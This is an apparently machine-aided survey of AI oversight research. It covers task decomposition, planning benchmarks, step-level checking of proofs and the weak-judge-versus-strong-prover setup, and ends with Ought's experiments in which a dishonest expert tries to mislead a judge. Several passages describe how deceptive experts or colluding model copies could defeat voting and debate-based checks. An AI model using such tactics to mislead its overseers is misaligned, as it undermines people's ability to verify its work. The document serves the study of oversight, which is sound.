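EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, later tried splitting arithmetic problems into steps with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. In one experiment, the model evaluated expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 in one go or step by step from the innermost bracket outwards. Working in steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% on the simplest expressions and from 1.6% to 17% on the most deeply nested. Adding blank spaces to the direct version slightly lowered accuracy, so the extra length of the text didn't explain the gain.

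Problems that branched were harder. Splitting them raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22% at the first level, but only from zero to 0.9% at the third. These scores may be a little too low, since the published example of the prompt contains mistakes, such as giving f(5) as 5 and then using the correct value, 44. On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing, whether or not the examples in its prompt included worked steps. EleutherAI thought the worked steps still skipped the difficult ideas.

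This is now out of date because models routinely write out intermediate steps. The experiments also tested only whether splitting a problem into parts helps a model solve it.

### From shortest paths to transit systems

A route through a network is a simple plan, with a starting point, permitted moves and a goal. It is also a puzzle where clean splitting starts to break down. To find the first point on the way from x to y, the overseer asks the model that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by taking a random neighbor of x. If both candidates really are one link away from x, it keeps the one closer to y. (The published listing has "from z" at this step, which must be a slip for y.)

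One of the sub-questions is the original question, so this tree would never end if written out. The decomposition works as a training method because a random neighbor is sometimes better than the model's current answer, so the answers gradually improve.

A judge could confirm with five lookups that a five-link route leads from x to y, but would need a search to confirm that no shorter route exists. In a debate, an opponent who knew a shorter route could refute the claim that none exists by naming that route.

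Christiano and colleagues also sketch how to break down a real planning decision, the choice between two transit system designs. The first sub-questions ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what risks each has. Each sub-question splits further. For example, comparing construction costs involves finding similar projects, estimating their costs and working out how this project differs.

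Some of these leaves are factual, such as current passenger numbers, while others depend on values. Weighing immediate costs against distant ones, for example, involves interest rates, which someone can look up, but also how much the city cares about the future. Combining the answers takes more value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable.

The example therefore has many sub-questions but no answer key. An experimenter could test some of the leaf questions, for example by asking judges to estimate the construction costs of finished projects, but good scores on those would not show that the judges had weighed the parts correctly.

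### Why plans are hard to split

The parts of a plan usually depend on each other, unlike those of Ought's frog question, where the volume of the frog doesn't depend on the volume of a cell. If three people each plan one day of a trip with a total budget of $900 and each spends $400, every day may look reasonable but the trip costs too much. Giving each person $300 keeps the trip within budget, but the day with an expensive flight may become impossible while the other two days have money left over.

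Order also matters, since the second day has to start in the city where the first ended. Other requirements apply to the whole trip. For example, if the traveler wants variety, two people planning separately may pick the same restaurant without knowing it.

In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) built a travel planner around these problems. A coordinator gives each day a city and a suggested share of the budget, and separate copies of the same model plan the days in parallel. A shared record tracks money spent and places chosen, and blocks any choice that breaks a limit shared across days. If a day turns out to be impossible, its planner reports the reason and the coordinator tries a different division.

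The system was tested on TravelPlanner, a set of 1,225 travel requests in which a plan succeeds only if it meets every requirement. It was also tested with one component removed at a time.

| System | Success on the 180 validation requests |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 52.8% |
| No reporting back to the coordinator | 48.9% |
| No parallel planning | 45.6% |
| No shared record | 43.2% |
| No coordinator | 39.8% |
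| One planner for the whole trip, with the same model and training method | 45.6% |

Without the shared record, the share of plans that broke the variety rules rose from 8% to 34%. With neither the record nor the coordinator, the divided system did slightly worse than a single planner. This suggests splitting a plan carelessly can be worse than not splitting it. But the single planner's results varied a lot between training runs (from 32.5% to 50.4% on the test requests), so the difference could be due to chance.

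Splitting the planning clearly helped with budgets. On five-day trips, the single planner met the budget requirement 98% of the time on the first day but only 42% on the fifth. The divided system still met it 91% of the time on the fifth day. Bui and colleagues think a single planner keeps track of the budget less well as its notes accumulate. Some of the decline could also come from the money running out towards the end of a trip.

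A judge who checks a plan one day at a time faces the same problem as the separate planners. Each day can pass its check even if the trip as a whole fails, so a tree for judging plans needs extra leaves that check the total cost, repeated choices and the connections between days.

### Why a finished plan is often easier to check

During planning, every choice affects the others. In a finished plan the choices are fixed, so a checker can test one requirement at a time. For a trip, it can add up the prices, look for repeated restaurants and compare where one day ends with where the next begins.

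*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) shows how useful a program that checks plans can be. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, succeeded on 5.6% of TravelPlanner requests with one attempt. When it made up to 800 separate attempts and the program checked them for a successful plan, the figure rose to 55.6%. With the same limit on attempts, it reached 95.6% by revising and combining its best plans, using the program's comments on what was wrong. Passing the remaining requests to a larger model raised success to 100%.

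The checker in this experiment was exact code, so the result is only weak evidence of what a fallible judge could achieve. Lee and colleagues left less reliable forms of feedback to future work.

A program can also check only the requirements somebody has written down. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes needs that a traveler doesn't state, such as the facilities someone with a disability requires. GPT-5.6, the best of the 15 models tested, met these needs in only 46.3% of the relevant tasks, but passed each of the other checks at least 86.7% of the time. TREK's scoring program has a list of the facilities each kind of traveler needs, but a human judge would have to think of them.

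A claim that no plan exists is also harder to check than a proposed plan, because the judge has no plan to read. In TREK, 267 of the 800 requests are impossible, and the right response is to refuse and identify the cause, such as the budget. As with the shortest path, an opponent could expose a false refusal by producing a plan that works.

### A million moves without a mistake

Towers of Hanoi is a planning puzzle that is easy to split into smaller problems once somebody knows the strategy. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

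Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that models that had to write out the whole solution to the Towers of Hanoi did well up to five or six disks, but their success rate then dropped to zero. Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks by making a separate model call for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model that does no extended reasoning.

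The system prevented mistakes by repeating each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. If one call in a thousand gives a wrong answer, a run without voting would contain about a thousand mistakes. Requiring a three-vote lead would reduce the chance of even one mistake in the whole run to about one in a thousand.

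That calculation assumes mistakes are independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the idea that long solutions mostly fail through small slips. Models in that study received an explicit method for a ten-disk puzzle, and their accuracy fell with the number of moves as expected if random errors were accumulating.

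Voting works well against slips, but it would not stop a dishonest expert, because copies of a model that share a reason to deceive can all vote for the same wrong move. The same can happen if they share a false belief. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and fixed each step in advance as a single move. They call this a test of execution and leave the discovery of strategies mostly to future work, although a version that split up the problem itself showed promise on multiplication.

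### Current scores on planning sets

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) tests models on the kind of problems used in planning competitions, because on everyday tasks it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or remembering. One example is Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Early models did badly. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that OpenAI's o1 did much better but was "still far from saturating" the benchmark.

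Scores have changed a great deal since then, and stronger models have come out since the results in the table.

| Question set | Earlier result | More recent result |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, four kinds of problem | o1 far from saturation in 2024 | About 97% to 99%, Gemini 3 Flash |
| New problems modeled on a 2023 planning competition | 0 of 360, GPT-3.5 | 245 of 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| TravelPlanner, test requests | 0.6%, GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 | 52.7%, HiMAP-Travel with an 8-billion-parameter model |
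| TREK, solvable requests | None | 46.2%, GPT-5.6 |

The recent PlanBench scores come from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In the same tests, GPT-5.4 scored 7% to 49% by itself, and 90% to 100% when it translated the problems into a formal language and gave them to a conventional planning program.

The low scores may be partly due to the settings or the marking. GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on these problems without a planning program, and it is hard to see why a smaller, older model would plan so much better than GPT-5.4. La Malfa and colleagues had a model compare each plan with a reference answer, which is less reliable than running the plan, since most problems have more than one valid solution.

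Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, avoided this problem by checking every plan with a validation program. They also wrote new and much harder tasks. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and the best conventional planner solved 234. After the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231.

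The original TravelPlanner result comes from *TravelPlanner* (2024). The 52.7% in the table is not directly comparable with Lee and colleagues' 95.6%, because their model could consult the checking program while it worked. Qi and colleagues point out that the original benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to put free-form plans into a standard format before the program checks them, so an error at that stage could affect the score. Each request in TREK comes with a reference answer that gets full marks, so a perfect score is possible.

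Models also have room to improve at planning with a large collection of software tools. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 77%, and most other models scored below 60%.

### Which of these tested a weaker judge

Almost none of these studies tested oversight. EleutherAI, Meyerson and colleagues, and Bui and colleagues tested whether splitting a task helps a system solve it. Lee and colleagues tested problem solving with the help of an exact checker. The scores on PlanBench, the competition problems, TravelPlanner, TREK and PlanBench-XL also measure how well a system solves problems. Christiano and colleagues came closer, because their overseer couldn't answer the harder questions alone, but its job was to produce training answers, and it never had to decide whether to believe an expert who might be lying.

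*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) sets up a puzzle with a weaker judge. A trusted but limited model, the verifier, exchanges messages with a stronger, untrusted model, the prover. The verifier can't solve the problem alone, and the two models' goals are not fully aligned. One of the problems is graph isomorphism, which means deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points.

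By their standard, a protocol is valid if the verifier usually accepts true claims and, whatever the prover does, usually rejects false ones. This is stricter than requiring good average accuracy against one particular expert.

A textbook example shows how a weak judge can meet such a standard. An expert claims that two networks are different, and the judge can test the claim without comparing them. The judge secretly picks one network, scrambles the names of its points and asks the expert which network it was. A capable expert can always tell if the networks are different but can only guess if they are the same, so ten rounds would expose a false claim more than 99.9% of the time.

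Planning datasets could support tests of this kind, because their validation programs already provide an answer key. The experimenter would withhold the program from the judge, have an expert hide one broken requirement in an otherwise good plan, and limit how much the judge can read. Towers of Hanoi would also work. A judge who checks 1,000 random moves of a 20-disk solution has about a one in a thousand chance of finding a single illegal move. In a debate, an opponent who had found that move could point to it.

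## Maths and programming exercises

Like puzzles, maths and programming exercises have exact answers, but they don't come with a strategy, so somebody has to work out how to divide them. Their solutions have visible steps, and a specialist can mark the line where a proof or program goes wrong. Experimenters have used these exercises to test whether people can hand over work in self-contained pieces, and whether a judge can find the first wrong step in somebody else's solution.

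### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, Ought ran a game called Relay to test how people hand over work. Players took turns at maths problems from the website Project Euler, which need both an idea and a short program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In Relay, each player had ten minutes and then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Work on a problem ended when a player reached an answer that the website accepted.

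In total, 103 programmers spent about 48 hours on 40 problems. Of these, 25 problems had at least five turns, and players solved four. (An update that Ought published at the time gives slightly lower totals of 98 people and 47 hours, over 281 turns.)

Solving four out of 40 problems is a better result than it sounds, because the problems received little time. Fifteen had fewer than five turns, or at most 40 minutes of work. Excluding the longest chain, the average problem received about an hour, and each new player spent part of that time reading. One chain's answer was off by only 0.00000001, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

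Some players started with a ten-page document and spent their whole turn reading it. Others found a clear next step. On one problem about primes, that step was to write a fast primality test, which a player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

The longest chain had 41 players and failed after almost seven hours. Its problem asks how many numbers below 10^40 contain all ten digits and have neighboring digits that always differ by one, such as 9876543210. The program recorded which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The program would have rejected 9876543210, where the 9 appears only at the start. This bug was still there when the last player finished, and it is probably a large part of why the chain failed. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the code in ten minutes, which was very little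 time.

Ought noticed that it helped when players tidied the notes for the next person, kept a list of tasks, and wrote tests for parts of the problem. A small test on ten-digit numbers would have caught the bug, because the program would have counted none when one number qualifies, 9876543210.

Ought concluded that Relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players, but drew no firm conclusion about factored cognition. Most players were inexperienced, and they took several turns to learn that leaving the problem in good order for the next player mattered more than making progress themselves. Some could not have solved the problems alone, so a chain may have failed for reasons other than the splitting. Ought also didn't compare the chains with similar players solving the same problems alone.

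The game also tested the hypothesis only loosely, because every player could read the whole problem. The pieces were self-contained only when an earlier player had made them self-contained.

### How a right answer can hide a wrong step

A judge who sees only the final answer can miss a mistake. The following short solution to the question "What is the largest number whose cube is nine times the number?" has a planted error.

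1. Call the number x, so x³ = 9x.
2. Dividing both sides by x gives x² = 9, which has the same solutions.
3. The numbers whose square is 9 are 3 and −3.
4. The larger of these is 3, so the answer is 3.

The answer is right but step 2 is false, because zero also solves the first equation and dividing by x loses that solution. If the question had been how many such numbers there are, the same reasoning would have given two instead of three. Someone who marks only final answers would give this solution full marks, and training on those marks would reward dividing by x without checking whether it can be zero.

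On hard problems, model solutions often reach the right final answer despite containing a wrong step. For their benchmark *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions written by open models. Among the solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on school maths, 18.8% on the competition problems in the MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets that go up to olympiad level.

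Arguments about programs can also contain faults even when their conclusions are correct. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued for the correct verdict on each of 648 programs, either that the program worked or that it had a bug. Programmers found faults in 323 of these arguments.

### Marking every step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a checker on step-by-step marking. People labeled 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, as positive, negative or neutral. They stopped at the first wrong step in each solution, which kept the work close to that of judging whole solutions. The checker estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution.

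"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested a checker trained on human labels for each step of a solution. The checker chose the best of many solutions to each problem, and 78.2% of its choices on 500 MATH problems had the right answer. On 234 questions from recent exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a checker trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions. These scores measure how well a checker picks out right answers, not how often it locates mistakes.

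ProcessBench tests that directly by asking the checker to name the earliest wrong step or say that every step is right. Steps after the first error are hard to mark because they may follow from a false step, as step 4 does in the example above. Three people with doctoral-level maths examined each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more if the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few of the experts agreed, so the hardest cases may be missing.

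The score, called F1, combines the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on sound) / (sum of the two accuracies)

A checker that finds the first error in 50% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of sound ones scores 2 × 50 × 90 / 140 ≈ 64. A checker that passes every solution scores zero, even if most of the solutions are sound.

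*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the same score on harder material, namely proofs that leading models wrote for recent competitions. It marked every step and counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) added two sets of research-level mathematics.

| Test | Solutions | Who marked the errors | Best result |
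|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 3,400 by 12 open models, from school to olympiad level | Three to five experts per solution | F1 of 87.9, o1-mini |
| Hard2Verify | 200 by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | Maths specialists, with three rounds of review | F1 of 75.7 for the first wrong step, GPT-5 |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers | The papers' authors, in notes on later corrections | About 60% of 109 known errors found, GPT-5.4 mini |
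| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 AI proofs of research problems | Two or three mathematicians per proof | 71% of 24 errors found, GPT-5.5 |

Surprisingly, o1-mini, a small model from 2024, holds the ProcessBench record. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong et al., 2026) reports lower scores for two newer models, 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7. Its figure for o1-mini is identical to the one from 2024, so it was probably taken from the earlier paper, and the models may not have had comparable settings. The scores therefore don't show that models have got worse at checking since 2024.

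Fan and colleagues also trained a checker with only 4 billion parameters, raising its score from 60.3 to 85.2. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scores 56.5. The new checker labeled every step, but its reward depended only on whether its verdict on the final answer was right. Its step labels improved anyway, presumably because finding a wrong step helps in judging the answer. Fan and colleagues expect this training to work less well where the steps and the outcome are only loosely connected. On records of AI agents using tools, their best checker found the first error only 49.1% of the time.

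### When the solver is stronger than the checker

The solutions in ProcessBench come from open models from 2024, so a current model that checks them is usually stronger than the model that wrote them. Oversight requires weaker models to check stronger ones. Hard2Verify is closer to this setting because many of its checkers are weaker than the models that wrote the proofs. Their scores are much lower than on ProcessBench. On the same task, Llama 3.3 70B drops from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised checker, drops from 78.3 to 37.3.

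Weak checkers fail mostly by approving nearly every step. Claude Sonnet 4 missed most of the stronger models' mistakes, while its own mistakes were the easiest for every checker to catch. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a similar weakness on logic proofs, where every model's accuracy fell when it was measured only on incorrect proofs.

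Pandit and colleagues are optimistic because models were more accurate at checking their own steps than at writing them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 60% of the steps in a solution are right, a checker that approves everything will also be right about 60% of them, so a checker with any ability to spot mistakes will score higher than the solver. The models also checked their own work, so the result doesn't show what a weaker checker could do.

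Longer reasoning improved the marking of individual steps, raising the small model gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote among several quick judgments hardly helped.

Other evidence suggests that small models can find more errors than they usually report. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had models judge olympiad proofs that people had already graded. Qwen3.5-35B scored 76.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.7%, where the score is the average of a model's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often, sometimes because they filled a gap with their own argument and then gave the proof credit for it.

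Naik and colleagues used this habit by prompting the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs. They then combined 12 calls, most with different instructions, such as checking how the proof used known theorems, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%. In effect, they divided the checking by type of error instead of by part of the proof. However, the prompts came from a search that used graded proofs, which a supervisor facing a new kind of problem may not have.

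FindTheFlaws is useful for testing a weak judge because it separates noticing that a solution is flawed from explaining the flaw. On science questions, GPT-4o was close to the best models of early 2025 at noticing that a solution was flawed, but much worse at explaining why. Most oversight tests credit a judge for rejecting a flawed solution even if its reason is wrong, though the same judge may reject a sound solution next time.

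The collection's five datasets cover maths and science, medicine, programming, law and Lojban. Some of the errors are mistakes that models made naturally. Others were planted, and specialists reviewed or rewrote many of these. For difficult science questions, the specialists tried to write flawed solutions that would fool a non-expert with internet access. In 2025, top models matched or beat the human specialists on most of the datasets, and Lojban was the clearest exception.

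Even specialists can disagree about what is wrong with a piece of reasoning. When an explanation reached the right verdict on a program for faulty reasons, an expert's description of the fault matched the reference description only 26.4% of the time. Tests that mark the location of an error also assume that the error has a specific location, but some bad arguments don't go wrong at any specific point.

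### Splitting a proof before checking it

Most of these tests give the checker the whole solution. Barkallah and colleagues tested whether splitting it first would help. A model rewrites a proof as a set of modules, each with its assumptions, conclusion and reasoning. The same model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct, and a final model call is used to determine which objections matter.

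One flawed olympiad solution shows why stating the assumptions helps. The solution proves that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative, but later treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since 1 and −2 have different signs but the set {1, −2} contains no number together with its negative. The mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but a checker who sees the earlier result next to the later claim only has to compare them.

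On the 16 research-level proofs, a single run with modules found 66% of the errors, and a check of the whole proof found 54%. About three quarters of the objections were justified with either method. On Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but using modules produced 28% fewer false alarms.

Checking the original steps one at a time did not work as well, with or without the rest of the solution in view. A step in an ordinary proof often depends on other parts of the proof, much as a turn in Relay depended on what earlier players had done. Rewriting the proof makes the pieces self-contained, but there is a risk that the model doing the rewriting will repair a mistake or add a new one. Barkallah and colleagues had a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences.

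*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) also supports checking proofs in parts. Strictly checking each step caught all ten invalid proofs, while checking whole proofs caught eight. With so few proofs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A checker can also separate finding possible errors from confirming them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system called OSVerify, in which one model proposes errors in a solution and another decides whether each is real. The design relies on earlier evidence that models which can't find a mistake can often correct it once told where it is, and debate depends on a similar advantage.

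### What machine-checked proof settles

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which every symbol has one exact meaning. A program checks that each step follows from the ones before it. If the program accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. No judge has to assess the steps, so a dishonest expert gains nothing from writing persuasively.

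Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people intended. For example, three integers satisfy x³ = 9x (−3, 0 and 3). But if someone declares x to be a natural number, which in Lean means 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean will accept a correct proof that there are exactly two solutions, even though the original question was about integers.

Ordinary proofs can also address the wrong problem. In *ComBench* (2026), which tests models on olympiad combinatorics, 20% of the proofs that lost marks lost them mainly because they tried to prove the wrong claim. Barkallah and colleagues therefore separately check whether each proof in their research-level test addresses the assigned problem. Checking every step would not reveal this error, because every step can still be valid.

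A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so formalisation can save a judge a lot of work. It saves less when the statement depends on many new definitions, since a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that formalising research could take months or years of expert work and that formal libraries still lacked much of modern mathematics. AI agents have since made formalisation much faster.

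Formal tools may also help to check ordinary proofs. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses formal verification to help locate the first wrong step. A failed check is hard to interpret, though, because the step may be false, the translation may be wrong, or the system may not have found the proof.

An oversight test could use the gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning. The experimenter would give the judge theorems with machine-checked proofs, changing one definition in half of them, and see whether splitting each statement into parts helps the judge notice the change.

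## Reading questions split among people who each see a fragment

Anyone who reads a film review can check an answer about what the critic thinks of the film, but no program can. Questions like this are a little closer than proofs or puzzles to the questions people most want help with. They are also easy to turn into a test, because an experimenter can handicap the judge just by withholding the text.

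Ought ran three experiments with only human participants, each of whom worked on a small piece of the problem. The 2018 experiment used questions from a school test, the 2019 experiment used album reviews, and the one published in 2020 used film reviews.

### SAT questions in 90-second pieces

Ought had groups answer reading questions from the SAT, an American university admission test. The questions ask about a short passage, and the groups worked on them in Mosaic, a web app for building trees of questions. Each question or sub-question had its own workspace, where one person at a time could answer it or split it further. This was factored generation, so nobody proposed answers for a judge to check or tried to mislead the others.

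Splitting a question by yourself can seem easier than it is, because you remember why you asked each sub-question. As of July 2018, Ought had tried Mosaic only informally, with one user at a time. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) describes the next step as a test with about five people, to see how much harder splitting becomes when each person is truly isolated.

The sessions that followed worked like this:

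1. Seven to ten people joined online for an hour. They came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations.
2. Ought entered several reading questions. The second session had five.
3. The app gave each person one workspace at a time, usually with a limit of 90 seconds. The person could write an answer, or ask sub-questions and pass some of the time budget on to them.
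4. The app had people settle the sub-questions before anyone returned to the question above them.
5. Participants discussed problems and strategies in a chat.

Ought ran seven sessions, about one a week. Six used SAT questions, and all but the last had time limits. Ought originally planned to have a person hand out the work, but automated this step when it proved too difficult.

Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, and they finished only a few of those they attempted. Ten minutes is less than seven 90-second turns, so most of the extra time presumably went to writing sub-questions and working out what other people meant. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, but the sessions were too short to test this.

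The participants already knew the research and often changed the way they worked, so even a success rate would be weak evidence of how ordinary people would perform. Stuhlmüller later explained that Ought kept the experiments small on purpose, to get feedback on the design, and that scaling up any of the early versions would have been a mistake.

### Character limits and oracles

A 90-second limit forces people to split their work, but it also makes them rush. If a group fails, the experimenter can't tell whether the question was hard to split or people ran out of time. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text a workspace could take in and send out, for example to 400 characters. People could then think for as long as they liked about a small amount of text, and fast readers no longer had an advantage. The experimenter still has to record the time spent, because a character limit doesn't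 limit total time.

Ought added oracles, people with unlimited time and all the background information, to make the trees smaller. The oracles directly answered the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether splitting works, and left the more interesting ones to the other participants.

Suppose a question asks why the narrator of a story turns down a job. One sub-question might be which paragraph mentions the job. People could clearly find that paragraph by searching one each, so an oracle can give the answer. Another sub-question might be whether the narrator's remark about a brother shows envy or concern. The answer depends on context that may not fit in a short message, so this sub-question is worth leaving to people who see only a fragment.

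Oracles save time, but a success that relies on them shows only that people could handle the branches they were given. If an experimenter wrongly assumes that a branch is easy and gives it to an oracle, the test can't reveal the mistake. One safeguard would be to have ordinary participants work through a few of the oracles' questions in full, chosen at random.

Groups also needed shared habits. For example, participants had not settled whether to use all the time they received or return what they didn't need. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

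### Album reviews with a dishonest expert

After switching to factored evaluation in 2019, Ought added experts, one of them dishonest, who proposed answers. The texts were album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork, and the main question was always what the reviewer thought of the album.

1. Two experts read the whole review and each gave an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get a plausible but wrong answer accepted.
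2. A judge saw the question and both answers, but could read no more than 650 characters, which is too little for a whole review.
3. The judge either picked an answer or asked the experts a question. Each judge could ask up to six.
4. The experts gave competing answers to that question too. A new judge had to decide which of them was honest, and could ask further questions in the same way.
5. A branch ended when a judge picked an answer without asking anything.

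Neither expert could invent a quote or lie about where it appeared in the review, so the judges could rely on the quotes and their locations even though any other statement might be false.

Stuhlmüller showed how such questioning might go, using a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. One expert says the plan could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it, and the other says it had fundamental problems. The judge, who hasn't read the article, asks for the best argument that the plan could have worked and is told that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the same material.

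The judge then asks how strong this argument is. One expert calls it strong and the other says that certain claims refute it, so the next questions are whether those claims would refute it if true, and whether they are true. Eventually someone has to decide whether the programme's makers doubted that the idea would work at scale. One expert quotes a line about the material being bulletproof, and the other quotes a passage about how the makers built a small boat but doubted that an aircraft carrier was possible. A judge who knows nothing else about the project can see which quote answers the question.

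In the experiments Stuhlmüller described, the dishonest expert earned a reward for fooling the judge. The honest expert was asked to be accurate and received no reward for winning. The setup therefore tested how judges fared against a motivated liar, but not whether honesty would be the better strategy for an expert who cared only about the score. Stuhlmüller said in the long run the honest expert should be rewarded too.

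The trees could grow quickly. If every judge asks six questions, a tree has 6 sub-questions on the first level and 36 on the second, or 42 in total. A third level would bring the total to 258. Ought describes one extreme tree with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments. Twenty-two people worked on it for more than two months without reaching a final answer.

The Most Interesting Branch rule was meant to address this problem by limiting the two experts to one path. It made trees much smaller, but both experts had to agree on the path, and a dishonest expert has a good reason to steer the judge away from the branch where its answer is weakest.

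Ought had expected players to discover good questioning strategies once they had rules and feedback, but many of their tactics worked only for these rules or for music reviews. One strategy was to ask the experts how likely each answer was to be right and which parts of it might mislead. Another was to ask them what procedure the judge should follow, and then follow it. Ought thought none was good enough alone. It concluded that a few people needed to work on the problem intensively rather than now and then, and that a background in probability and logic would help.

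Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, so Ought planned to give each piece to several people and let them vote. Ought did not report how often judges chose the honest answer, and said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. The album reviews are therefore more useful as a design for new tests than as evidence that the method works.

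### Film reviews judged one step at a time

Another strategy from the album reviews was to have the experts write out their whole argument at the start, which fixes the size of the tree before any judge sees it. Ought used this approach with Roger Ebert's film reviews in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020).

The experiment used claim trees, which are arguments arranged as a main claim, the subclaims that support it, and quotes that support the subclaims. An example of a main claim is "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The procedure was as follows:

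1. An expert reads a randomly chosen review and writes a main claim about it. The expert must be at least 90% sure whether the claim is true or false, and this judgment serves as the answer key.
2. The same expert builds the best supporting argument, using subclaims and quotes.
3. A second expert reads the review and adds rebuttal quotes, which are meant to undermine steps in the argument. For example, a rebuttal quote might show that a supporting quote was taken out of context.
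4. Each judge sees one step. Some judges see the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the claim is if all the subclaims are true. Others see one subclaim and its quotes, and estimate how likely the subclaim is. Both groups also see the rebuttal quotes for their step.
5. At least four people judge each step. If their combined estimate is above a chosen threshold, the step passes.
6. The claim counts as true only if every step passes. One weak step is enough to reject it, which protects against false claims at the cost of rejecting more true ones.

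Ought combined the estimates by taking a percentile. If four judges estimate 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for a step, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges.

Ought compared three depths of argument. At depth 0, judges saw the main claim with no evidence. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it, in a single step. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims, and the average tree had 4.2 steps. Participants made 2,722 judgments in total.

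In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile used | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold for passing a step | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
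| Total trees | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The totals differ even though Ought says it limited the analysis to the 49 trees with enough judgments. The columns for depths 0 and 1 seem to include two claims, one true and one false, that are missing from the depth 2 column.

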